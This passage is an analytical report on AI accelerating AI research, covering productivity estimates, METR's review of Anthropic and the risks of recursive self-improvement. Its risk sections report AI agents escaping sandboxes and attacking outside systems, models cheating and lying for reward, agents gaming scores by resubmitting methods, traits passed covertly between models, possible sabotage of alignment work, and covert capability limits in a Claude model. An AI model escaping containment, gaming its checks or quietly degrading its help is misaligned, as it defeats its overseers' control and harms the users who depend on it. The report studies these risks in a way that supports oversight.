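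The estimate of the human share depends on rough assumptions. Tadepalli had no list of the tasks in AI research, so he used 96 tasks from METR's tests and assumed that an AI model can do every task up to a certain length and none that are longer. But length may be a poor measure of how hard a research task is for AI. An expert may need only ten minutes to decide to abandon an experiment, and the agents that tried to answer the questions of two unpublished papers were bad at such decisions, although they handled days of engineering. If the tasks left to people are short but hard, AI models with longer time horizons may automate fewer of them than Tadepalli's model predicts.

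### Choosing problems and judging results

In 2026, people still set the research agenda and decide which results to trust at every laboratory that has disclosed how it works. Outsiders can't say exactly how much of the work people still do. Anthropic has sorted its model research and development into 378 categories and rated how automated each one is, but Tadepalli notes that it published only the totals.

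Published tests don't support a neat split in which people supply the judgement and AI does the engineering. Cunningham and colleagues cite a study with more than 100 language researchers in which AI-generated research ideas were rated highly compared with human ones, though a high rating is weak evidence of good judgement because the idea may not work when someone tries it. They also cite four attempts at autonomous research that revealed weaknesses in both judgement and execution. According to the laboratories' own reports, recent models generally beat people who have 8 to 40 hours for an optimisation problem, but often fail at complex debugging.

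There are two good reasons to expect judgement to remain a bottleneck. The first is that adding more researchers may not make up for a lack of it. Tadepalli objects that the usual growth models imply that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. The second is that good judgement appears to make a large difference. Forethought cites a survey of eight AI researchers whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the best at their company instead of the typical one. These are only eight guesses, but they suggest that copies of an average researcher would be much less useful than copies of an excellent one.

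The best counterargument comes from security, where agents can make up for poor judgement by following far more leads than a person could. That works less well when each test requires a training run, so poor judgement does more harm when chips are scarce. If models learned to choose experiments well, laboratories would need fewer chips for the same progress. Forethought relies on this when it argues that smarter researchers could get round the compute limit, while more researchers of the same ability could not.

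Judging results can delay a laboratory even when its agents propose good changes. Human review already limits how many vulnerabilities Anthropic can report. It would also limit a laboratory whose agents produced a thousand promising training recipes a week if a person had to approve each one, although training a model with a recipe and measuring the result can replace some of that review.

People also supply some of the data by writing expert examples and building the tasks on which models practise. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* acknowledges that this becomes harder once models surpass the experts, because there are no better human examples to learn from. It predicts that progress will slow rather than stop, because reinforcement learning can already produce better data than any person can. Reinforcement learning works best where a program can check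 the answer, and is less useful for teaching a model which research questions are worth asking, because it may take years to find out.

### Which limits better recipes relax

Fixing a flaw in a training recipe directly eases some of these limits. If the fix halves the compute needed for training, the laboratory can train small test models with half the compute and repeat its last large run in half the time. It doesn't automatically get more AI researchers, because a model that takes less compute to train may take just as much to run. For example, a better optimiser that trains a model of the same size doesn't change the compute needed to run it. In Tadepalli's model, the compute needed to run AI researchers is the more likely bottleneck, so a search aimed only at training could miss the most important savings.

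Fixing a flaw in an architecture or training recipe reduces the work left to people only if the laboratory uses the saved compute to train a model that can do more of that work. A laboratory that instead uses less compute to train an equivalent of its present model still needs the same people for the same decisions.

Better training recipes do not increase the number of chips. When the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is below 1, the ceiling on research effort is proportional to the number of chips, so once AI labour is abundant, research effort can grow only as fast as the chip supply. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3x a year. A laboratory whose capacity grew at that rate could increase its research effort just as fast, which might sustain rapid progress, but the acceleration would no longer come from the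 software loop.

AI could help expand the chip supply, too. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, treat software as only one of three feedback loops. The loops that involve chips are slower because someone has to build factories and data centres and find power for them. Local opposition can also block construction. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report in The Economist that it led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

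## How much AI speeds up AI research today

Claude writes most of Anthropic's code, and the company's staff say it makes them about 12 times as productive. Yet the best outside estimate is that Anthropic's models are improving only about twice as fast as before. These figures can all be right because they measure different things. A model can write most of a company's code without making each researcher much more productive, and productive researchers may still have to wait for chips. Doubling the speed of research also wouldn't double the rate at which models improve, because part of the improvement comes from larger training runs.

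| Quantity | Latest figure for Anthropic | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Share of code written by AI | Over 80% in May 2026 | The company's own count |
| Output per researcher | About 12x | Informal staff polls, October 2026 |
| Speed of research | Just under 2x | The company's estimate in a private report, August 2026 |
| Speed of capability progress | About 2x, perhaps 1.3x to 3x | METR's assessment, October 2026 |

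### Code and individual output

The 80% figure, from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, covers merged code, which is code the company has accepted into its main codebase. Before February 2025 the share was in the low single digits. The share is a poor measure of how much Claude speeds up the work. If an engineer spends an hour a day typing code and Claude takes over the typing, the engineer saves at most an hour a day.

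The amount of code merged is more informative. Anthropic reported that each contributor merges eight times as much code per day as before AI. In METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argues that, under standard economic assumptions, this implies coding agents alone more than double individual researchers' productivity.

A simplified calculation shows what such a conclusion depends on. Suppose research output is proportional to

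code<sup>*s*</sup> × other work<sup>1 − *s*</sup>

where *s* is the weight of coding in research. If the amount of code rises eightfold and the other work stays the same, output rises by a factor of 8<sup>*s*</sup>. That is 2x if coding has a third of the weight, but only 1.5x if it has a fifth. The calculation also treats all code as equally useful, although an agent may write more code than a person would for the same job.

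METR's *Featured Research* describes a survey of 349 technical workers in which the median respondent thought AI tools had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR cautions that there are reasons to doubt gains of this size.

Anthropic's employees give much higher figures. In informal Slack polls in October 2026, they estimated that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times as productive on average. That was double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Staff voted with emoji reactions, and METR treated the results as very weak evidence.

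Anthropic's February 2026 risk report used a staff survey in its argument about the risks of automated research. In May, METR (2026) criticised this, concluding that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk because the sample was small and the questions were too coarse and poorly framed. METR's earlier research had also shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

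METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. METR did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* points out that the report also relied heavily on evidence Anthropic had not published. The October polls were even less formal than the February survey, so the twelvefold figure deserves little weight.

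Even if the figure were accurate, it would not mean that Anthropic's research was going 12 times as fast. By the formula for partly automated work, if AI sped up 55% of the work twelvefold and left the rest unchanged, research as a whole would go about twice as fast. A shortage of chips could also limit the speedup. If compute has two-thirds of the weight in research, as in Ho and Whitfill's middle case, 12 times the labour multiplies research effort by only about 2.3 (12<sup>1/3</sup>).

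### How much of the work AI leads

Another approach is to measure how much of the research AI does. Chan, Padarath and colleagues warn in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) that the existing data consists mainly of capability benchmarks, which may not reflect how far companies have automated their research.

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index rates the company's own research and development work by level of automation. At the fourth level, Claude leads the work and people supervise it. In September, Anthropic reported that 26% of its AI research and development had reached this level in August, compared with less than 1% in February. The company used its own models to make the ratings, so an independent check of a sample would be useful.

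Benjamin Todd extrapolated from Anthropic's data that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. thezvi quotes this forecast in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* as one of several with similar conclusions. But the jump from under 1% to 26% took only six months, a short record for forecasting more than a year ahead. Agents may also have taken over the easiest work first, in which case the rest will take longer to automate.

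The 26% figure can't account for a doubling in the speed of research on its own. If Claude did that share of the work instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would be only about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74), assuming the index weights work by the time it takes, which it may not. Most of any doubling would therefore have to come from AI helping with work that people still lead. Anthropic's staff likewise told METR that the speed-up came mainly from AI assistance rather than fully autonomous work.

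OpenAI announced in September that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that, under human direction, can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. However, Help Net Security reports that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours.

The time saved depends on how long those interventions take. A researcher who spends five minutes correcting an eight-hour task still saves most of a day, unless they have to watch the whole time to notice mistakes. The claim is about which tasks the system can complete, and OpenAI's figures don't show how much faster its research has become. The company's next goal is to have an AI researcher by March 2028 that can make progress on deep learning and alignment.

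### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed outside evidence on speed comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff examined Anthropic's internal records and held about 15 interviews from 12 August to 29 October. Besides benchmark scores, thezvi lists data on algorithmic efficiency, training compute, staff numbers, code and spending on AI agents.

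These records covered models that the public has never used. Anthropic finished training three of them, which METR calls Models 2, 3 and 4, between July and October. METR dated each model by when most employees got access, to place released and unreleased models on one timeline. It did not ask to test the unreleased models itself and relied on Anthropic's scores.

METR measured Anthropic's progress with AECI, the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It estimates that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5x to 2.8x).

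METR's overall conclusion also drew on interviews and evidence it could not publish. Most of the team thought Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They said they would not be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3x or 3x.

#### How stable the estimate is

The published confidence interval understates the uncertainty. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score and leaves out the uncertainty from choosing which models to include. Other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed give estimates from 1.1x to 2.9x, and METR found that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well.

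Difficulty matters because the index converts the tasks a model solves into a measure of capability. Suppose a new model solves five more tasks than the last one. This is a small gain if the benchmark has many tasks just beyond the old model's reach, but it may be a large one if there are few. The problem gets worse as models approach the top of the scoring range, and Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes that this is increasingly true of Anthropic's benchmarks.

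The estimate also depends on Anthropic's pace of improvement before October 2025, which METR acknowledges may have been unusually slow. If the normal pace was 20% faster than the one METR measured, the speed-up falls from 1.9x to about 1.6x.

METR got only 1.4x when it included models from all developers. According to Bot Mutiny, METR suggests the difference may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The evidence for some acceleration is fairly good, but the evidence for any particular number is much weaker.

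METR also lists reasons why it might have underestimated the acceleration. Some growth rates have risen further in recent months, and the index has at times grown more slowly than AI's real-world effects. But the index concentrates on tasks with easily verified answers. As with Anthropic's test of how much a model can speed up training code, a better score doesn't show that the model is better at choosing what to study.

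#### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. This is a subjective judgement, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about how large the share was. METR also thought other factors had probably played a large role when the acceleration began in late 2025.

Interviewees gave evidence for both kinds of cause. One researcher said that coding a single idea used to take a day or two, so some experiments were never run, and that people now test many more ideas with AI's help. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Each could be right about their own part of the company.

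METR was confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute. But hiring or extra chips for running agents may have contributed, so the doubling does not show that the loop meets Cunningham and colleagues' condition for self-sustaining acceleration.

If training compute kept growing at its usual rate, software would have to improve more than twice as fast to double overall progress. This example assumes, as Ho and colleagues do, that scores rise with the logarithm of effective compute. It also assumes that training compute normally grows 5x a year and software efficiency 3x. The table shows the yearly progress from compute and from software in natural logarithms, so that the two can be added.

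| | Training compute | Software | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1.6 | 1.1 | 2.7 |
| After total progress doubles | 1.6 | 3.8 | 5.4 |

Software progress would have to be about 3.5 times as fast as before, which means efficiency would rise 45-fold a year. If the starting rate were 10x a year, progress would have to be about 2.7 times as fast. These rates are industry-wide, so the result for Anthropic could be quite different.

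An efficiency gain of 45x a year would be extraordinary. METR did not expect a marked acceleration, because progress depends partly on compute and research has diminishing returns. One possible explanation is that reinforcement learning has improved performance on the kinds of tasks in the index more than it has improved models generally. Another is that the true speed-up is nearer the bottom of METR's range. At 1.3x, software progress would need to be only about 1.7 times as fast as before.

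#### The redacted evidence

METR's records on algorithmic efficiency could help decide between these explanations, but Anthropic did not allow it to publish them. The company had the right to redact anything not already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

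METR saw no bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would stop progress in the next 12 months. It had little confidence in this finding, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information. Outsiders can't judge whether its final view is better supported than the earlier ones.

Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies speed up. That is a good reason to withhold the methods behind an efficiency gain but a weaker one to withhold its size, since a competitor could learn much less from a single yearly figure about how to achieve the gain.

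The public therefore has to rely on METR's judgement. METR took no payment from Anthropic, but it accepted free use of the company's models. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to AI companies.

### Do Anthropic's own figures conflict with METR's?

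Anthropic had published lower estimates before METR's assessment. In September, its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which describes the model's abilities and risks, reported no sustained doubling in the pace of progress. thezvi describes the card's estimate as a speed-up of at least 1.5x. The system card for Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7x.

These estimates are consistent with METR's 1.9x, since all three fall within METR's confidence interval. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributes the difference between its figure and the 1.7x to newer, unreleased models. The extra models also help show whether an acceleration has lasted. One unusually good model can look like a change in the trend, but that explanation becomes less likely if later models stay on the steeper trend.

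Anthropic's August risk report is harder to reconcile with METR's findings. The company wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga (2026) reports that Anthropic had become less confident in this assessment because its most concrete tests no longer picked up gains in its models' abilities.

Anthropic's and METR's figures differ partly because they measure different things. Anthropic compared the speed of its research with how fast it would have gone without AI, while METR compared recent progress with progress in earlier years. Suppose progress is now 2 times the earlier rate and AI accounts for 80% of the increase. Without AI, progress would be 1.2 times the earlier rate, so AI makes it about 1.7 times as fast (2/1.2). The real effect would be somewhat larger, because AI was already helping in the earlier years. Still, METR's headline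 figure could be right even if AI has not yet doubled the speed of research.

But METR also saw a private version of the August report, which had a different tone and put Anthropic's central estimate just below 2x. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the overall effect exceeded 2x. From figures in the private report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97x. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

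METR separately reviewed the public report and concluded that it "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. The disagreement is mainly about how Anthropic described its evidence. A reader of the public report could reasonably have thought that the company was well short of a doubling, when its own best estimate was very close to a doubling.

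The distinction matters because Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks the company has already crossed it. McCandlish promised a report with Anthropic's analysis of its progress and where it stands under the policy. If the company's decision depends on whether the speed-up is 1.9x or 2.1x, current measurements are too imprecise to settle it.

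### Evidence from the rest of the industry

Progress across the industry looks steadier. The best score on Epoch AI's capabilities index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, with no clear acceleration in 2026, according to data from September 2026. This is evidence against a sudden doubling in the pace of progress across all leading companies.

A steady trend in the industry's best scores is weaker evidence against an acceleration at Anthropic, because a company that is catching up can improve faster than the best models. Suppose the best score rises 14 points in a year, and a company that started ten points behind catches up. Its models have gained 24 points, about 1.7 times the industry's rate. If Anthropic then stays in the lead and keeps improving as quickly, the industry's trend should become steeper too.

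Epoch AI's public trend also leaves out models that companies use only internally. thezvi accepts that, from public models alone, someone could argue that progress jumped once with Mythos and its rate otherwise did not change. That argument is much harder to make for Anthropic when its unreleased models are included. Other companies may have similar models, but nobody has published a comparable assessment of them.

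In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Ramez Naam interprets OpenAI's results on real research tasks as showing no improvement, even as its models' scores on other tests rose. This would weaken the case for acceleration more than a flat score on an ordinary benchmark, because real research tasks are closer to the work that would have to speed up for self-improvement to take hold. But Naam's evidence is about OpenAI, so it can't show that Anthropic's research has stayed at the same pace. A small set of difficult tasks can also miss improvement on easier research work.

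Revenue provides a check that doesn't rely on benchmarks, though it also depends on prices and marketing. Earlier in 2026, Todd found that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, had grown 3.2x in 2024 and 4.7x in 2025, and was growing at an annualised 8x in 2026. Much of this acceleration came from Anthropic's growing share of the total. OpenAI had been growing at 3x to 4x a year and Anthropic at 10x, so the combined growth rate could have risen in this way even if neither company had started to grow faster.

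The finding surprised METR's team, which had not expected a substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15x to 1.3x for the year. Part of METR's result will become easier to check if Anthropic releases Models 2, 3 and 4 or successors based on them. Outside researchers could then test whether the models perform as well on new tasks as they did on Anthropic's benchmarks.

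## What is lost when people leave the loop

Anthropic's staff attribute most of their recent speed-up to AI that helps human researchers, who can still stop an experiment that looks wrong. A loop without people would lose that check. In Isidore (2026), *Anthropic warns that AI will soon be able to improve itself*, Jack Clark asks how anyone could keep control of "fleets of scientists" far larger and faster than any before. Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, estimates about an even chance of an AI takeover if developers build AI as fast and as easily as they can, according to the introduction to his lectures, Christiano (2026), *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*.

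The usual argument that faster research leads to catastrophe has four steps. AI systems change models faster than people can review the changes, so a mistaken metric or an unwanted trait passes into the next model. That model is too capable for the tests and safeguards developers built for earlier ones, and companies and governments respond too late. Each step makes the next more likely but doesn't guarantee it.

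### Review falls behind

Thomas Cao, a professor of technology policy at Tufts University, warns in Cybernews' *AI builds its own successors* that engineers can become "rubber stamps" because they can't check agents' work in time. Anthropic reports that the amount of code per contributor has risen eightfold. Suppose an engineer spends two hours a day reviewing 400 lines, or 18 seconds a line. With eight times as much code, the same two hours allow just over two seconds a line, which is enough time to approve the code but not to understand much of it.

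Cao's warning is an expert's opinion, not a measurement. He suggests measuring oversight by how long engineers take to notice a problem and recognise how serious it is. OpenAI did badly by that standard in July 2026. National Law Review's *When AI Runs Itself* describes how agents from a group of more than 1,200 left their isolated test environment, coordinated on an improvised message board and attacked outside systems. No agent alerted a researcher, and OpenAI noticed nothing until one of the targets, another AI company, began tracking the attack.

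A laboratory could avoid rubber-stamping by adopting changes only as fast as people can review them. Anthropic already accepts this kind of delay with software vulnerabilities, where human review limits how many it discloses. But that delay does the company little harm, and it could lose its lead if it were slow to adopt better training recipes. This step of the argument is therefore partly a prediction about what companies will do under competition.

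### Faults that pass to the next model

Suppose a model grades its successor's practice answers and gives confident ones slightly higher scores. The successor learns to sound more confident, then grades the answers of the model after it. Each round changes little, so nobody sees a reason to intervene, but after several rounds the models may sound certain even when their answers are wrong.

Christiano argues that current training already has a fault like this. It rewards high scores, and the resulting models increasingly cheat and lie to get them. When developers penalise the cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly instead of stopping. If such a model helped to design the next one's training, it might pass on the same habit.

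Experiments on *subliminal learning* show that a trait can pass between models through data that seems unrelated to it. In one of the original experiments, described in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), Cloud and colleagues told a "teacher" model that it was obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned a "student" model on the numbers alone. The student sometimes inherited the obsession, naming cats as its favourite animal and answering questions with phrases like "Purrfect!"

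Cloud and colleagues found the effect in GPT-4o, the GPT-4.1 models and one of Alibaba's Qwen models, and another team found it in a small Google model. If traits can pass this way, developers can't rely on reading the training data to catch them and also have to test how the student model behaves.

The finding may not apply to every kind of training. The 2026 paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so the GPT results can't easily settle whether the effect depends on LoRA. All these experiments also involved fine-tuning an existing model, so they don't show that a trait would survive in a successor pretrained from scratch on data from many sources.

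People could also introduce a trait on purpose. Sarma and colleagues point out that research agents have insider-level access to a laboratory's most sensitive code, data and models, so someone who compromised an agent could subtly influence later systems.

Laboratories might hope that AI will do the safety research as well. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) considers a sequence of agents in which each helps to align the next, or make it behave as its developers intend. A scheming agent could sabotage the work, or the researchers might find no solution. The paper focuses on a third possibility, that the research looks convincing but contains errors that neither people nor agents notice. A laboratory that wrongly believes it has succeeded will go ahead with the next model, which it could have held back if it had known it had no solution.

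Whether inherited faults accumulate depends partly on how many the tests catch. Suppose each fault in a model leads, on average, to 1.5 faults in its successor. If tests catch half of them, 0.75 remain, and the number of faults shrinks with each generation. If tests catch only a fifth, 1.2 remain, and the number grows. Nobody has measured how many faults a model passes on, or what share the tests catch, at a real laboratory, so the claim that misalignment would compound is plausible but unproven.

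### Safeguards that models outgrow

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, describes modern AI as largely grown rather than designed. Researchers can study individual mechanisms in a model without being able to explain its overall behaviour. *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement* (Kumari, 2026) reports that the company finds it increasingly hard to determine exactly how capable a model is. Anthropic has a similar problem because its most concrete tests of research ability no longer register gains. Its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 also reports increased uncertainty after incidents involving its models' behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations.

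Cybernews reports that in September an OpenAI agent reached the internet from an environment the company had meant to isolate. OpenAI paused its most advanced reinforcement learning while it strengthened the safeguards. People could still stop the training after the isolation failed, but a loop that ran without them would need another reliable way to stop.

Daniel O'Connell of the testing firm EquiStamp predicts that a system able to make itself smarter would soon become as smart as possible, and would then get around any guardrail. This assumes that the loop accelerates strongly and that safeguards don't improve along with the models, and neither is certain. Progress slows down if the returns to research are below 1, and a large training run gives a laboratory weeks or months to prepare new tests. The prediction is much more worrying for gains from scaffolding, which a laboratory can adopt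 without training a new model.

### Institutions that respond too late

OpenAI warned in its 2023 safety framework that a burst of gains "could outstrip our ability to anticipate and react", according to Transformer. Tom Davidson of Forethought told Transformer that going slowly matters most when the most extreme risks are emerging. Faster research would shorten that period.

Some claims about the speed of recursive self-improvement go well beyond the evidence. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, says it will compress years of development into days. With training runs about as long as today's, Forethought's simulations mostly gave timelines of more than ten months, which is still little time to pass a law and build an agency to enforce it. Many organisations use the risk-management framework from NIST, the US standards agency, but it is voluntary.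 National Law Review notes that most such frameworks assume a person can observe a system, evaluate it and intervene.

Competition makes a timely response harder. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, argues that people lack even clear frameworks for thinking about the likely outcomes, and analyses the choice to start the loop as a game between two parties. Suppose that each of two companies adds an independent 10% risk of catastrophe if it starts. If both start, the total risk is 19% and neither gains a lead, so both would prefer that neither start. But if each values a lead more than it fears another ten points of risk, each will start whatever the other does.

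Clark says that the industry has an accelerator but no brake, and cites the Cold War as evidence that rivals can stabilise an arms race. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* reports that Anthropic has indicated it won't pause alone, because the least cautious developers could then catch up. The two-company example follows the same reasoning, which explains why Anthropic wants any slowdown to be coordinated worldwide.

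### Repairing safety failures automatically

The kind of search that finds waste in a training recipe might also find ways to make models safer. The best evidence comes from Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, an August study from Anthropic and its fellows programme. They built automated alignment researchers from Claude Opus 4.8 and gave them ten failures to reduce in small open models. The failures included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief), power seeking, privacy violations and compliance with disguised harmful requests.

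For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research and the other agents' results, wrote a short paper proposing a training method, and trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program then measured how much of the gap to a perfect result the method had closed on each of three to five safety benchmarks. The score was the geometric mean of these fractions, so an agent couldn't succeed by improving one measure and ignoring the rest. For example, a method that closed 60% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would average 40% but score zero.

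The researchers also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities, and kept one safety benchmark hidden from the agents. For each of the ten failures, the top-scoring method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger, and in nearly all cases to simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. When the agents optimised only one benchmark, the result did not generalise, which supports the worry about mistaken metrics.

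"Mitigated" does not mean "eliminated". In two comparison runs on sycophancy, the complete system closed only 23% and 29% of the gap.

Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 people who had worked on AI safety for an average of 2.5 years. These people submitted ideas for seven of the ten failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. However, the agents and the people worked under very different conditions.

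| | Automated researchers | Human researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Up to 48 hours per failure | Up to 8 hours per idea |
| Attempts | About 150 scored methods per failure | 30 ideas in total |
| Could they revise after seeing results? | Yes | No |
| Cost per hour | About $4 per agent | $150 per person |

Taking the best of 150 noisy scores also favours the agents. Even if all 150 methods were equally good, the highest score would probably be more than 2.5 standard deviations above their true level. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this bias and don't treat the result as a direct contest. They add that researchers at leading laboratories might have done better. More surprisingly, agents did no better on these tasks when they started from a human idea than when they chose their own direction.

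In another experiment, closer to recursive self-improvement, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had received little of Anthropic's usual alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best version, trained on only about 2,400 examples, scored 65% on a safety audit, compared with 72% for the released model. This suggests that a weaker model can help align a stronger one, at least against the ten known failures that the audit can measure.

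The study's reassuring results do not extend to failures that nobody has identified, because an agent has no benchmark for them to improve on. Some failures may also appear only when a model works for days, so each test is slow. Chen and colleagues warn that alignment could then improve more slowly than capability, for which feedback is easier to get. They did not test whether the gains survive later reinforcement learning. Their checks covered only mathematics, college-level knowledge and instruction-following, so a method could have harmed other abilities unnoticed.

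The automated researchers also cheated sometimes. A monitor caught 39 cases among 1,601 methods (2.4%). In most of them, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. None of the methods that the study reports came from these cases, but more elaborate cheating might have escaped the monitor. Automated search is effective against faults that developers can already measure, but it does little about the undetected errors that most concern its critics.

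### Thresholds set by companies

*Iron Makes Iron* reports that Anthropic, in an amended filing for its share offering, told investors it "may imminently meet" its safety policy's definition of dramatic acceleration. A threshold based on speed measures what people worry about, but with a delay. Analysts need results from several models to establish a new trend, so research may have been going twice as fast for months before anyone can confirm it.

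In a post quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*, OpenAI says that fully autonomous recursive self-improvement isn't happening and that nobody should pursue it until it is safe. A company could follow this rule while its engineers approved thousands of changes they hadn't understood. For this reason, *Iron Makes Iron*, whose author works at OpenAI, insists that people should control AI development in fact and not just in name.

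Pachocki thinks voluntary commitments may not be enough. He suggests that OpenAI's framework and Anthropic's policy could develop into mandatory standards involving outside auditors, governments or international bodies. For now, each company sets its own threshold and decides whether it has crossed it.

### The limits on Claude Fable 5

Anthropic tried another approach when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. According to the system card, which Willison quotes, the company limited the model's effectiveness on customers' requests about developing frontier language models, such as those involving pretraining software, systems that spread training across many machines, and AI chip design. Anthropic said it did this because recent models could accelerate their own development. It expected the limits to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

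At first, users would not have known when the limits applied. The original card said that Fable 5 would give less effective help itself and would not pass such requests to a weaker model, although Fortune (2026) described it as silently doing so. A developer could have mistaken deliberately poor code for an ordinary error and left a new flaw in a training recipe.

Researchers protested, and by 10 June Anthropic had given up the secrecy, as Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. The company apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and promised to make the safeguards visible. It kept the limits, although Willison and others wanted it to drop them.

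Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, objected that Anthropic had restricted the wrong people. He argued that a laboratory that has the best model and wants to slow recursive self-improvement should stop using the model for frontier research and let everyone else use it. The frontier would then stay where it was "by definition", and no single company would pull ahead. Anthropic had done the reverse, which he thought advanced the frontier and concentrated power. Howard does not want a slowdown himself and would rather open the technology to as many people as possible.

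Howard's rule would not stop the frontier from advancing for long. If the best model scores 160 on some index and a rival's scores 155, the rival could use the better model to reach 161 and advance the frontier. The rival would then have to stop, and a third company could overtake it. Progress would probably be slower and less concentrated, but it would continue. Howard's criticism that Anthropic is inconsistent is stronger. The limits kept outsiders from using Fable 5 fully for frontier research, but Anthropic continued to use its own best models as before, and its loop runs on that internal use.

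### Proposals from policy organisations

Sarma and colleagues at RAND identify a lack of systematic reporting on automation and a security risk from research agents. Both problems are worth fixing however fast AI progresses. Better reporting would help outsiders notice an acceleration, and tighter limits on what each agent can access would reduce the damage from a compromised one.

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) wants agreement in advance on what should trigger closer monitoring, coordinated action or a pause. *IST Launches Initiative for Managing the Risks from Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) announces an $875,000 grant from the Future of Life Institute for this work, which also includes procedures for escalating a concern and guidance written with developers. IST expects self-improvement to come from many compounding gains in models, tools and the systems that coordinate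 agents, rather than from one breakthrough. A single trigger is therefore hard to choose, because each gain may look routine. Working with developers gives IST access to people who understand the systems, but developers also have an interest in lenient thresholds.

More than 1,300 employees of American AI companies have signed an open letter asking the government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues respond by proposing thresholds for severe risk. If a company exceeded one, the government would give it incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to making automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI. They are unsure whether pacing would do more good than harm, so they focus on steps that would help even if the danger proves small. The Institute for Progress, where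 Fist and Khan work, also recommends incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers and at least $84 million a year for the US government's AI standards centre.

*Iron Makes Iron* warns against rules that treat every use of AI to improve AI as dangerous, since developers have used AI this way for years and a broad ban could hold back fields such as medicine. The narrower proposals largely avoid that objection, but they depend on measurements that companies don't yet publish and on cooperation between rivals. Researchers from American organisations and from Chinese institutions, including Fudan and Tsinghua universities, set some precedent for cooperation by writing *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* together (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025). However, the two countries' governments and companies have much more to lose by slowing down than the researchers do.
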